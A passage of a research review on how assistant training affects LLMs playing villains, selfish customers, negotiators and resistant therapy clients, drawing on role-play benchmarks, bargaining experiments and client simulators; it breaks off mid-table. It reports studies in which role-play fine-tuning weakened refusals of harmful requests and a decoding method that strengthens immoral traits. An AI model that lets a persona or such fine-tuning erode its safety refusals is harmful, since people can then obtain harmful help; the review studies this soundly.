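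The traits also leave much of the variation unexplained. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's average penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89.

A scene between two manipulative rulers shows how a model can misplay a villain. Queen Maeve wants to enter King Erawan's tower, and in the novel she tries to seduce him. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits and lost 8 points for inconsistencies. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and threats and lost 16.

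Claude's characters also gave away secrets too easily. Maeve revealed where a key was, and Erawan, who was supposed to be paranoid, talked about his family history. A simulated customer written this way could sound furious and still volunteer all the information the agent needed.

A model can also use hostile language without working any differently. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), Claude agents with disagreeable personalities insulted each other while writing software together, but they completed about as many milestones as agents with the default personality (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). An evaluator who checks only whether a simulated customer sounds angry could easily miss that its behavior is otherwise unchanged.

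### Is assistant training the cause?

Yi and colleagues attribute the models' weak portrayals of villains to safety training. However, their experiment compares different characters played by fully trained assistants, rather than the same model before and after safety training, so other explanations are possible.

The largest drop comes at the egoists, although the villains do the most harm. This fits a broader habit of being considerate and helpful better than a specific aversion to harmful content, which should produce the largest drop at the villains.

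Yi and colleagues also point out that Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, rank much lower for playing villains than for general conversation. But their study did not measure how much safety training any model had. Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning scored 0.75 lower for villains than for paragons, and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.72 lower.

The scores also give some reason to doubt that models play villains poorly because they have seen too few of them. Villains make up only 2.6% of the characters in the full Moral RolePlay dataset, compared with 27.5% for egoists and 23.6% for paragons. If rarity were the problem, models should play egoists about as well as paragons and villains much worse, but the scores show nearly the opposite. This isn't conclusive, because the shares describe the benchmark's source material and not the models' training data.

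Deceitful characters may also be harder to write, since the writer has to keep track of both what they want and what they pretend to want. If so, the gap should exist before assistant training. Finally, the judge model, which Yi and colleagues do not name, may share the tested models' preferences and mark down unpleasant characters even when the portrayal is accurate. If the judge caused the gap, human raters should not find one.

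Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested several of these explanations in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote detailed profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had five open models play the characters. Every model scored lower when playing immoral characters, both in single-question interviews and in longer scenes with three characters.

Of the 211 characters, 109 came from well-known films, dramas and animations, and the rest were newly invented. Including both is a useful check because a famous character's name can itself give a model cues about how to play the part, as Peng and Chen (2026) report in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*. A character's fame made little difference to the scores, so unfamiliarity with particular villains is unlikely to explain them, at least when the model has a detailed profile.

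Jun and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct from successive stages of assistant training. In the table, a mostly immoral cast has at least two immoral characters out of three. Fidelity measures how well the characters match their profiles. The overall score also includes how human the characters seem and how good the story is.

| Training stage | Overall, mostly moral cast | Overall, mostly immoral cast | Fidelity, mostly moral cast | Fidelity, mostly immoral cast |
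|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example replies | 19.70 | 15.37 | 15.88 | 13.44 |
| DPO on ranked replies | 25.42 | 17.79 | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 26.81 | 20.28 | 15.24 | 7.58 |

After DPO, the overall gap grew from 4.33 points (the paper prints 4.53, which does not match its averages) to 7.63. Fidelity to immoral characters fell by almost half, while fidelity to moral characters rose slightly. This change is the strongest evidence here that assistant training is part of the cause. It also agrees with Nguyen's very different coin-flip test, in which the same model's bias towards harmless requests rose sharply at the DPO stage.

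Reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding did little to restore fidelity to immoral characters. *CRPO*, which introduces a training method for role-playing models, reports that reinforcement learning aimed at solving problems often makes characters less faithful. In OLMo, reinforcement learning slightly lowered fidelity to moral characters but raised the overall score for both moral and immoral characters, so its effect depends on the measure used.

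The OLMo comparison covers one model family and starts after the imitation stage, which is already assistant training. The gap at that point could come from the imitation stage or from some characters being harder to play. Separating these two causes requires testing a base model.

### Changing one character at a time

Jun and colleagues also rewrote moral characters as immoral ones while keeping their basic personal details. Qwen3-235B's score in the three-character scenes fell from 38.06 to 15.89. Rewriting immoral characters as moral ones raised the model's score only from 29.66 to 33.13.

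Morality cannot explain the whole drop, because the characters rewritten as immoral scored far below those who were immoral from the start. Rewriting probably made some profiles less coherent. Even so, changing only the character's goals lowered the score by 12.11 points, so a few lines of a profile can have a large effect.

Scores fell least when the immoral material was in a character's personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and most when it was in the character's motivations, especially goals and moral values. A simulator could therefore reproduce a customer's brusque manner but fail to pursue the customer's goals.

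To strengthen the parts of a profile that models underplay, the researchers developed field-aware contrastive decoding. At each step, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) twice, once from the full profile and once from a version without most of its immoral entries. The method combines the two predictions:

z̃ = z_pos + α × (z_pos − z_neg)

Here z_pos and z_neg are a possible next token's scores with the full and reduced profiles. The setting α, which was 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the method favours tokens that the removed entries make more likely.

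With this method, Qwen3-8B's fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38. A judge biased against unpleasant characters would probably have lowered the score. People also rated moral characters above immoral ones on a five-point scale, 3.19 to 2.69 for Qwen3-8B and 3.63 to 3.39 for Mistral Small. Only one person rated each sample, so the size of the gap in human ratings is uncertain, but a biased judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

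### The trade-off between safety and fidelity

Two studies from 2025 trained models to play characters and measured the effect on their safety. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on role-play data and raised the share of villains' dialogue from 0% to 50%. As the share rose, the model matched its characters' knowledge and style better but did worse on safety questions about offensiveness and bias.

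In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct separately for each of 95 characters. The average role-play score, based on word overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, and the drop was larger for more villainous characters.

These results do not show that a model must become unsafe to play a villain well. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data seem harmless. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for training examples whose answers the model was more likely to give under unsafe instructions than under the character's description. They then trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour on those examples while it learned the role.

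In a test with ten characters, this method gave a role-play score of 26.91, compared with 26.62 for ordinary fine-tuning. The model refused 92.50% of harmful requests from the same set, compared with 76.40% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method therefore avoided most of the safety loss while keeping the gain in role-play.

Contrastive decoding more than doubled Qwen3-8B's fidelity to immoral characters, but a safety classifier flagged only 0.69% of those characters' lines, up from 0.30%. Jun and colleagues conclude that ordinary decoding also suppresses villainous lines that are not unsafe. For example, a simulated customer can lie about a damaged parcel without being more willing to help someone build a weapon.

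### Selfishness in ordinary roles

A simulated customer may care more about getting a refund than about being pleasant, or may leave out a fact that weakens the claim, but rarely has to be cruel. A negotiator has to hide the worst price they would accept. These roles need the self-interest of Level 3 without the malice of Level 4, so the drop at Level 3 is more worrying for evaluations than the poor portrayal of villains. Bargaining experiments can test whether this weakness leads models to concede too much.

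The egoists in Moral RolePlay are also more extreme than most customers. A customer who exaggerates a complaint to get a discount may be closer to the "flawed but good" level, where models score almost as well as they do with paragons.

*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested more ordinary roles. GPT-4o wrote the profiles and situations, in which a role's incentives conflict with ethical expectations, such as profit against environmental protection. In one, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. Each of the benchmark's 23,871 dilemmas has two options, and a judge model classifies the choice and the reasoning behind it.

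Twelve of the 17 models chose the ethical option more often than the one that served the role. The share of choices that favoured the role ranged from 12.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 58.5% for GPT-4.1. It fell from 51.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 23.0% for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Making the dilemmas harder had little effect.

Lai and colleagues interpret this as a failure to follow the role's values. But GPT-4o wrote those values to oppose the ethical ones, and nobody in these jobs answered the dilemmas. Many real compliance officers would report the problem. The results show that models often resist a selfish role, but not that they are more ethical than the people they portray.

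A persona's description can still affect how much a model gives in. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) measured the agreeableness of 275 personas with a personality questionnaire and found that more agreeable personas were reliably more sycophantic. The personas include a monk, a trauma therapist and an investor who strips struggling factories of their assets.

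That relationship may not hold when a model has no assigned character. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found little or no link between agreeableness and sycophancy in models with their default personas. A model's answers to a personality questionnaire are therefore a poor basis for choosing a simulator that will resist pressure to agree.

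## Bargaining experiments

In role-play tests, models played self-serving characters poorly, but the scores depend on a judge's view of what suits the character. In a bargaining experiment, the researchers set the value of every possible deal to each side beforehand, so they can measure a concession in money. Language models often concede more than they need to, especially as sellers. Weak strategy explains many of these losses at least as well as trained agreeableness does. Some recent models are hard to bargain with.

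### The price of a concession

Suppose that a buyer would pay up to 100 for an item that costs the seller 60. Both gain from any price in between, and the gap of 40 is the surplus they have to divide. The buyer's share is:

share = (V − P) / (V − C)

Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller's cost is 60, which leaves a surplus of 40 to divide. At a price of 80, the buyer gets 20 of the 40, or 50%. Now suppose the buyer is the system being tested, and an over-cooperative simulator plays the seller and settles at 70. The buyer's share rises to 30 of the 40, or 75%, although the buyer has negotiated no better.

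The two sides gain a combined 40 at either price. A concession only moves money between them, so a measure of their joint gain cannot detect it. If they fail to agree, they lose that 40. A seller who takes 70 because the buyer is about to leave may therefore have done well. The lower price is a sign of over-cooperation only if human sellers in the same position would have held out for more.

### Early models as buyers and sellers

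*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for pairs of language models. In one game, the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's limit is 60. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 played both roles, and for most pairs the average price was below the midpoint of 50. GPT-4 was the toughest buyer. It paid 41 on average, which left the seller 5% of the surplus.

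Some of the apparent generosity came from confusion. In 20% of its games as a buyer or seller, GPT-3.5 mistook the production cost of 40 for the price it was supposed to sell at.

GPT-4 made subtler mistakes. The final price tended to rise with the first price proposed (rank correlation 0.716), and both sides tended to propose the average of the last two offers. When the buyer's limit was about ten times the seller's cost, the buyer answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of trials, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Telling this buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as a requirement, even when the seller had asked for less than the middle.

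Emotional pressure also worked on GPT-4. An opponent told to fake desperation raised its payoff by 20%. Telling the opponent to be cunning and insulting worked less reliably. When two players bargained over $100, the insulting player got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because other games ended without a deal.

### People and models in the same game

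*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models concede more than people do by having both play the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip, so someone who values blue chips at $0.20 can gain by selling them to someone who values them at $0.90. Each player proposes three trades. The other two players accept or reject each one, and if both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade.

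The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States, who each played two games and received their gains from one game as a bonus. Groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents then played from the same starting positions. A Bayesian agent is a program written for this game that starts with all the values its opponents might have, rules out those that conflict with their decisions so far, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

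The table shows the results with three colours of chip. The possible surplus is the largest total gain that leaves nobody worse off than at the start.

| Players | Share of possible surplus captured | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested in accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
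| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o groups captured about as much surplus as human groups, with no significant difference for two, three or four colours. But a GPT-4o proposer gained only about a third as much from an accepted trade as a human proposer. Its offers left much of the gain to whoever accepted them, which cannot be seen from the group's total surplus.

The proposer's gain is a better measure of concession than the number of chips. A proposer who trades two chips worth $0.10 each for one worth $0.90 gives up more chips than it receives but gains $0.70. Both measures support the same conclusion.

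Some of these poor offers may come from bad arithmetic. The models had instructions to propose only trades that would gain them money, yet Gemini's accepted proposals in the two-colour game lost it $0.31 on average. People could see on screen what their chips would be worth after a proposed trade, while the models had to work this out themselves when proposing.

Qian and colleagues suggest that the models' generosity comes from training on cooperative conversations, a general caution, and a learned aversion to unequal outcomes, but they did not test these explanations. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and about 90% of these models' offers were to trade one chip for one other chip. Such trades rarely lost the proposer money but also rarely gained it much, so these models were cautious but not especially generous.

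People often offered as many chips as they asked for, and many described fairness or mutual benefit as a goal, so a simulator that bargained like the Bayesian agents would be a harder opponent than most people. The groups never traded with each other, so the results do not show how much a person or a tested system would gain from trading with GPT-4o.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities can give up something they care little about in return for something they care about more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested whether models do this. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open-weight model, negotiated the sale of a car. They had to agree on ten terms, including the price, model, interior, warranty and delivery date. Each side had its own randomly drawn weights for these terms, and some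 negotiators also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

In the table, a score of 0 is the worst deal a side could accept and 1 is its ideal deal. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
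| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller received the list, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. However, the scores appear to cover only completed deals, and more negotiations failed in this condition. If failed negotiations count as zero, the buyer's score is almost unchanged (0.57 without the list and 0.56 with it), while the seller's still falls, from 0.39 to 0.31.

The reasoning that the models wrote before each offer showed that they had understood the list. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers had identified the seller's priorities with an accuracy above 0.7. Sellers were slower to mention the buyer's priorities.

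To see where the advantage went, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same side's previous one. They calculated how far the new offer moved towards the other side's wishes, c, and towards the negotiator's own priorities, g:

c = Σ_f max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

g = (1/K) × Σ_k sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

Δ is the change in the offer on one term. In the first formula, d_f is +1 if the negotiator believes the other side wants more of term f and −1 if it believes the other side wants less. In the second, θ_k is the negotiator's own weight for term k, and the sum covers the negotiator's K most important terms. A seller who offers the interior the buyer wants and asks for a higher price in return makes both c and g positive.

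The language models rarely managed this. When c was positive, g was usually close to zero or negative. When the two sides wanted different options for the car's model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price than sellers who got their own choice, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

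Sellers' offers tended to favour what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers' offers tended to go against what they believed the seller wanted. The same model played both roles, so a general tendency to please cannot explain the whole result. The experiment does not test whether agreeableness depends on the role, but it could, since selling a car to a customer is closer to an assistant's usual work than buying one is.

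Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price followed the first price named much more closely than it followed the weight either side gave to price. A benchmark's choice of who speaks first could therefore affect its scores. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) varied who opened and the seller's opening price in sales of a camera. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $445 when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when it made the first offer itself. Going first did not help the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, which paid $476 after the seller's $520 opening and $486 after its own.

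Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to plan a trade before every offer by naming a term to concede, a term to demand and a concrete package. Among informed pairs, the plan made almost no difference to the average distance from an efficient deal, which is one that neither side could improve without hurting the other. That distance was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, but that could be chance, because two batches with no information and no trade plan, which should have given similar results, had failure rates of 13% and 5%.

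### Agreeableness or weak strategy?

A negotiator can end up with a poor deal because it is agreeable or because it is a weak strategist, so the final price alone does not show which was the cause.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose sycophancy as a possible cause of early concessions and equal splits. They measured how often two Llama models reached agreement, how efficient the deals were, and whether the models bid honestly in an auction, but they did not test the proposed cause.

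In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. If the first agent receives a units of A and b units of B, their joint gain is:

(2a + b) + (100 − a) + 2 × (100 − b) = 300 + a − b

The maximum is 400, when each agent takes all of the good it prefers. An even split of both goods gives 300, or 75% efficiency. In free conversation, the two models' successful deals averaged 75% and 76%. Even splits would produce about this score, but so would deals in which one agent gave away 90% of both goods, because a and b would still be equal. The score therefore shows that the agents missed a good trade, but it doesn't show whether either was too generous.

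A set format for offers raised the efficiency of Llama 4 Scout's deals to about 83%, while Llama 3.1 8B's stayed at 76%. In the auction, where honest bidding was the best strategy, Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. These results show that the two models differ in strategy, but Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that they did not directly test sycophancy.

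Other mistakes are hard to explain as attempts to please. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and then returned to $480. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen3-30B buyer exceeded its budget in about 10% of negotiations, which may please a seller but also breaks an explicit instruction.

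Liu and colleagues also had sellers beg, and they attribute buyers' losses to "artificial empathy". Their figures suggest that sympathy reduced the buyer's share only slightly. GPT-5.4 captured 44% of the surplus in its deals with an ordinary seller and 42% with a begging one. Its share fell to 14% with an insulting seller and 2% with a stubborn one. The instructions for these roles probably also changed how firmly the seller bargained, so the differences do not isolate the buyer's reaction to emotion.

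Some failures look like giving in under pressure. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model dividing hats, balls and books with an opponent. Hats and balls were worth 5 each to the model, and books were worth nothing. After the opponent resisted its first proposal, the model agreed to take only one book. Agreeableness could explain why it gave way, but accepting a worthless item also suggests poor strategy, since even an agreeable negotiator with some strategic sense would have asked for a hat.

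*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examined the effect of assistant training more directly, using 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and an assistant-trained model from the same developer. The researchers gave each model the record of a game up to the point where a human player had to accept or reject an offer, and measured the probability it assigned to each choice. The human players had not known that their opponents were language models.

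Among the pairs of base and assistant-trained models that passed the researchers' checks, the base model's predictions correlated more closely with people's choices in 75 of 79 comparisons for games about dividing money, and in 25 of 26 for price negotiations. Telling the models to act selfishly did not remove the base models' advantage. In the first round, however, the assistant-trained models were more often the better predictors. They also predicted choices better in games with only one round, so assistant training had not simply made them worse at predicting behavior in games.

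This is good evidence that assistant training makes models worse at anticipating how people respond as a negotiation develops, but it is not evidence that the training makes models concede. A model that overestimated every chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points would have the same correlation as one that estimated every chance correctly.

The bargaining results are more direct evidence of weak strategy than of trained agreeableness. Models misread their goals, make erratic offers and fail to use the information they have, and none of these experiments compares how much the same model concedes before and after assistant training. The two causes can also combine, since a model that cannot plan a good counteroffer may agree instead.

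### Models that bargain hard

Liu and colleagues trained their Qwen3-30B buyer with reinforcement learning. The reward for a completed deal was essentially the buyer's share of the surplus. A failed negotiation earned 0, and an offer above the buyer's budget earned −1.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Sellers then kept refusing, and few negotiations ended in a deal. The buyer next raised its opening offers slightly and reached more agreements. Later in training, it lowered its opening offers again but kept the seller talking for longer, and about 90% of negotiations still succeeded.

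| Buyer, against a Qwen3-30B seller | Negotiations ending in a deal | Buyer's share of the surplus in those deals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before this training | 73% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B after this training | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 44% |

In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56. Before the training, it opened at $50 and went straight to $56 when the seller asked for $60. Afterwards, it opened at $10, rose to $30 and bluffed that it could go no higher, and the seller accepted.

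The model had already been through assistant training when it improved, so assistant training had not made it permanently too quick to concede. The improvement does not show why the model conceded earlier, because the reward could have taught it strategy, made it less agreeable, or both. The small model that settled for a book also became less likely to give in after a rejection when its developers trained it with reinforcement learning.

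Models can bargain better without retraining. Oh and colleagues gave buyers formulas for their own gains, which led them to estimate the seller's cost and calculate what each price was worth. All six newer models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored higher in single-product negotiations, while the average share of negotiations ending in a deal stayed at about 96%. The score combines the buyer's surplus, the reduction from the asking price and how well the product matches what the buyer wanted. The higher scores are further evidence of weak strategy, although the formulas may also have reminded the models to put their own interests first.

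Deals were much less common when the same six models had to raise their offers in set steps from half their budget to all of it. Only 36% of these single-product negotiations ended in a deal. A simulator that follows such a schedule could make a tested seller look incompetent simply by not adapting.

Oh and colleagues also report that buyers did better in markets where either side could misrepresent information, scoring higher and reaching a deal about 11 percentage points more often. Most of that difference comes from negotiations over several products, which the comparison market did not include. In single-product negotiations, the average score of the five older models rose only from 1.20 to 1.27, out of a maximum of about 3, and the share of deals hardly changed.

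Some models are tough sellers without any special training. When GPT-5.4 played both sides in Liu and colleagues' tests, the buyer got about a fifth of the surplus in completed deals. With a buyer's value of 100 and a seller's cost of 60, that would mean a price of about 92. The early models in NegotiationArena, by contrast, usually sold below the midpoint. A benchmark with GPT-5.4 as the seller could therefore underestimate how well a tested buyer would do against human sellers, but Liu and colleagues made no comparison with them.

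## Reports on simulated therapy clients

Counselling has no equivalent of the price in a bargaining experiment, which shows how much a simulator conceded. It is still a revealing case because real clients often avoid questions, play down their feelings or reject advice. Counsellors call this resistance. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as avoiding or reducing the self-disclosure a counsellor asks for because disclosing causes discomfort or anxiety. Handling resistance is part of a counsellor's job, so a simulated client who agrees to change after a few messages leaves out something that trainees need to practise and tests need to measure.

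Counsellors have noticed that some simulated clients are too willing to change, and researchers have built others that resist more. Counselling systems score differently with resistant clients, but not all of their scores fall.

### Patients who were too ready to change

*Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) introduced SimPatient, a program for practising motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. GPT-4o plays a patient with an alcohol problem, who appears on screen as an animated character. After each exchange, it updates four scores for the patient's state of mind, such as confidence in resisting cravings. Between sessions it invents an event, such as a relapse at a party.

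Ten professional counsellors and eight students completed the study, each holding three ten-minute sessions with one patient. On average, they rated the realism of the changes in the patient's state of mind at 7.94 out of 10. In interviews, however, several said they wanted more resistance. One professional complained of "the perfection of the client" and another asked for "some really hardcore resistance". A student said real patients relapse more often. Some participants also found the patient unconvincing when it was supposed to lie about what it had done between sessions. The ratings alone would not have revealed these problems.

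Experienced counsellors have met many real clients, so they can recognise that something is missing from a simulated one. But their comments do not show how often a real client would have resisted in the same conversation. A person who has chosen to seek help may be as ready to change as SimPatient's patients were. Counsellors may also ask for difficult patients because these give better practice, not because most patients are difficult.

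Steenstra and colleagues suggest that assistant training is the cause, since earlier research found that models trained on human feedback tend to be agreeable. They did not test this, and the instructions given to the simulated patient could also be responsible.

### Patients told to resist advice

GPT-4o also played much more stubborn patients in CARE, another training program for counsellors. Experienced counsellors helped write these patients' instructions, which told them to respond to encouragement with hesitation and included the rule "Don't be so self-aware or good at recognizing your own problems". The same model played both eager and reluctant patients, which suggests that instructions explain at least part of the difference. The scenarios and participants also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

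In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested CARE with 94 novices in the United States and Britain who had less than a year of counselling experience. Everyone chatted by text with three patients:

- For the first ten minutes, they talked to a man who felt lonely after the holidays.
- For the next 20 minutes, they talked to a veteran in court-ordered therapy who wanted to see his children.
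- For the last ten minutes, they talked to a young adult with low mood and family problems.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to practise with or without AI feedback during the middle conversation. The feedback pointed out strengths and weaknesses in their messages and suggested alternatives. Classifiers then measured how often participants used four counselling skills well or badly in the first and last conversations. The table shows the change between those conversations, in percentage points, in the share of participants' messages that used the skills well or badly. A reflection is a message that repeats or rephrases something the client has expressed.

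| Type of message | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Good use of empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Good reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

The 15-point difference in empathy is the clearest effect of the feedback. The improvements in reflections and questions are less certain, because neither stays significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests.

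Poor suggestions fell by about the same amount in both groups. Louie and colleagues think this happened because the patients kept rejecting suggestions. The patients did not respond differently to empathy, so participants without feedback had little reason to keep showing it. The last patient was also less open about emotions, which may have led participants to ask questions instead.

If this explanation is right, trainees learn from a simulated patient's reactions, and a patient who welcomed every suggestion could teach them to give too many. The study had no such patient for comparison, so it does not establish that resistance caused the improvement.

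At least 88 of the 94 participants gave each patient 5 or more out of 7 for authenticity. But the participants were novices with little experience of real clients. They disagreed about the patients' resistance. One welcomed it as preparation for difficult clients, while another found the patients cold and became discouraged. A third thought the patient was stuck "in a loop" of polite refusals. This participant said that by the third or fourth question, most real people would call the suggestion a good idea and promise to follow it, just to end the conversation.

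This objection shows a problem with measuring cooperation by what clients say. A reluctant client and an over-cooperative simulator can give the same answer, and the difference may appear only later, when the reluctant client does not follow the advice.

### Resistance written into real conversations

ResistClient, the simulator that Liu and colleagues built, includes this kind of false agreement. It can give two kinds of cooperative reply and five kinds of resistant one:

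- Controlling resistance includes interrupting the counsellor or rejecting the direction of the conversation.
- Emotional resistance includes anger, despair and breaking down.
- Defensive resistance includes questioning the counsellor's competence or methods.
- Avoidant resistance includes changing the subject or evading a question.
- Compliant resistance is vague or superficial agreement without real engagement.

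DeepSeek-V3.2 added client resistance to 1,761 of 1,849 real counselling sessions in Chinese. It first wrote a profile of each client, covering their problems, the causes and their sources of support. It then looked for things the counsellor had said that might provoke that client. Where it found one, it rewrote the client's reply to be resistant and adjusted up to three later turns to fit. Compliant resistance was the most common kind.

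Liu and colleagues argue that ethical and privacy screening removes difficult exchanges from public datasets, so they rewrote the sessions. Their argument is plausible, but because of the rewriting, a language model's judgement and the researchers' rules determined how much resistance the data contained.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict the client's type of reaction, the reply and the reason behind it. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. Before replying, the model considers the client's profile, assesses the situation and decides how to react. Four counsellors scored these three steps (r₁, r₂ and r₃), the reply itself (r₄), and how well the reply matched the decision (r₅). The rewards for the four parts of the output were:

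R = (r₁, r₂, r₃ + r₅, r₄ + r₅)

Because r₅ counts towards both the decision and the reply, the model loses reward twice if it decides to be defensive but then writes an agreeable reply. Each token's learning signal is the sum of the standardised rewards for its own part and all later parts, so a good reply also raises the signal for the early reasoning.

The researchers compared ResistClient with three other simulators in full sessions, using 50 client profiles and the same AI counsellor, SoulChat2.0. Patient-Ψ plays a client from a profile, with no instructions to be difficult. AnnaAgent adds a random emotion at each turn, and the third simulator sets the client's receptivity to low.

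| Simulator | Cooperative replies | Average turns | Realism (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | 87.9% | 11.2 | 1.87 |
| AnnaAgent | 78.6% | 12.7 | 1.95 |
| Low receptivity | 62.3% | 16.7 | 2.01 |
| ResistClient | 60.8% | 17.9 | 2.39 |

The low receptivity setting reduced cooperation almost as much as ResistClient's training did. ResistClient's main advantage was its realism score, but the four counsellors who gave that score had also checked its training data and scored the replies it learned from. ResistClient had therefore already learned their preferences, and independent counsellors might see a smaller difference. The comparison also included no real clients, so a cooperation rate of 87.9% could be too high or 60.8% too low.

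Another test used the counsellor's side of 100 rewritten sessions. ResistClient and six prompted models wrote the client's replies, and each model's resistance was compared with the dataset's labels. ResistClient's F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary resistance, was 74.4%. GPT-5.1 scored 61.0%, and Qwen3-8B without the extra training scored 41.7%. ResistClient had an advantage because its training data came from the same dataset.

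The prompted models were given instructions describing each kind of resistance. They resisted at a similar rate to ResistClient (about 36–45% of replies, compared with 38%), but often at different moments. Liu and colleagues attribute over-compliance to assistant training, but they did not test a base model. Their results suggest that assistants can play reluctant clients when told how, although they may not do so convincingly.

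The researchers also tested eight AI counsellors with ResistClient, which resisted in 38–52% of its replies, depending on the counsellor. SoulChat2.0 was rated highest for handling resistance (2.14 out of 3) and MeChat lowest (1.61). The researchers did not test the eight with compliant clients, so the results do not show whether resistance changed their scores or their order.

### Resistance that depends on the counsellor

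In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested counselling systems with both resistant and cooperative clients. They argue that many simulated clients start to follow the counsellor after a few turns, which makes the therapy appear to work. Their simulator, CARS, needs no extra training. It gives an ordinary assistant (DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main tests) a detailed procedure for deciding when to resist.

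The procedure comes from cognitive behavioural therapy, which tries to change the beliefs and thoughts that contribute to a person's distress. Each client has a diagram linking their beliefs to the resulting thoughts, feelings and behaviour. At each turn, the model checks whether the topic relates to one of these beliefs and whether the counsellor's approach confirms it.

Suppose a client believes that trying anything difficult leads to failure. If the counsellor sets demanding homework without discussing it, the client may see this as confirming the belief and change the subject. A counsellor who first questions the belief may meet no resistance. The model also tracks the client's mood on a scale from 0 to 100, and a client whose mood falls very low can end the conversation.

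Four experts rated the DeepSeek version 3.87 out of 5 for showing the intended kind of resistance and 3.96 for resisting at suitable moments. Their ratings show that the behaviour was plausible for the invented client, but they don't show that real clients resist as often.

### Scores with resistant and cooperative clients

Qin and colleagues tested 19 counselling systems, including four versions of their own STREAMS, in which one model chooses a strategy and another writes the reply. The cooperative clients followed the design of Patient-Ψ. DeepSeek-V3.2 played all the clients and also judged the conversations, so its biases could have affected the results through both roles.

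The table below gives scores on CTRS, a scale of skill in cognitive therapy, with each system's rank among the 19 in brackets. Qin and colleagues report the scores with resistant clients and the differences between the two conditions. The scores with cooperative clients are calculated from these figures, assuming that a positive difference means a higher score with cooperative clients, as their discussion implies.

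| Counselling system | Cooperative clients | Resistant clients |
|---|---|---|
| STREAMS-RG | 9.75 (1st) | 8.94 (2nd) |
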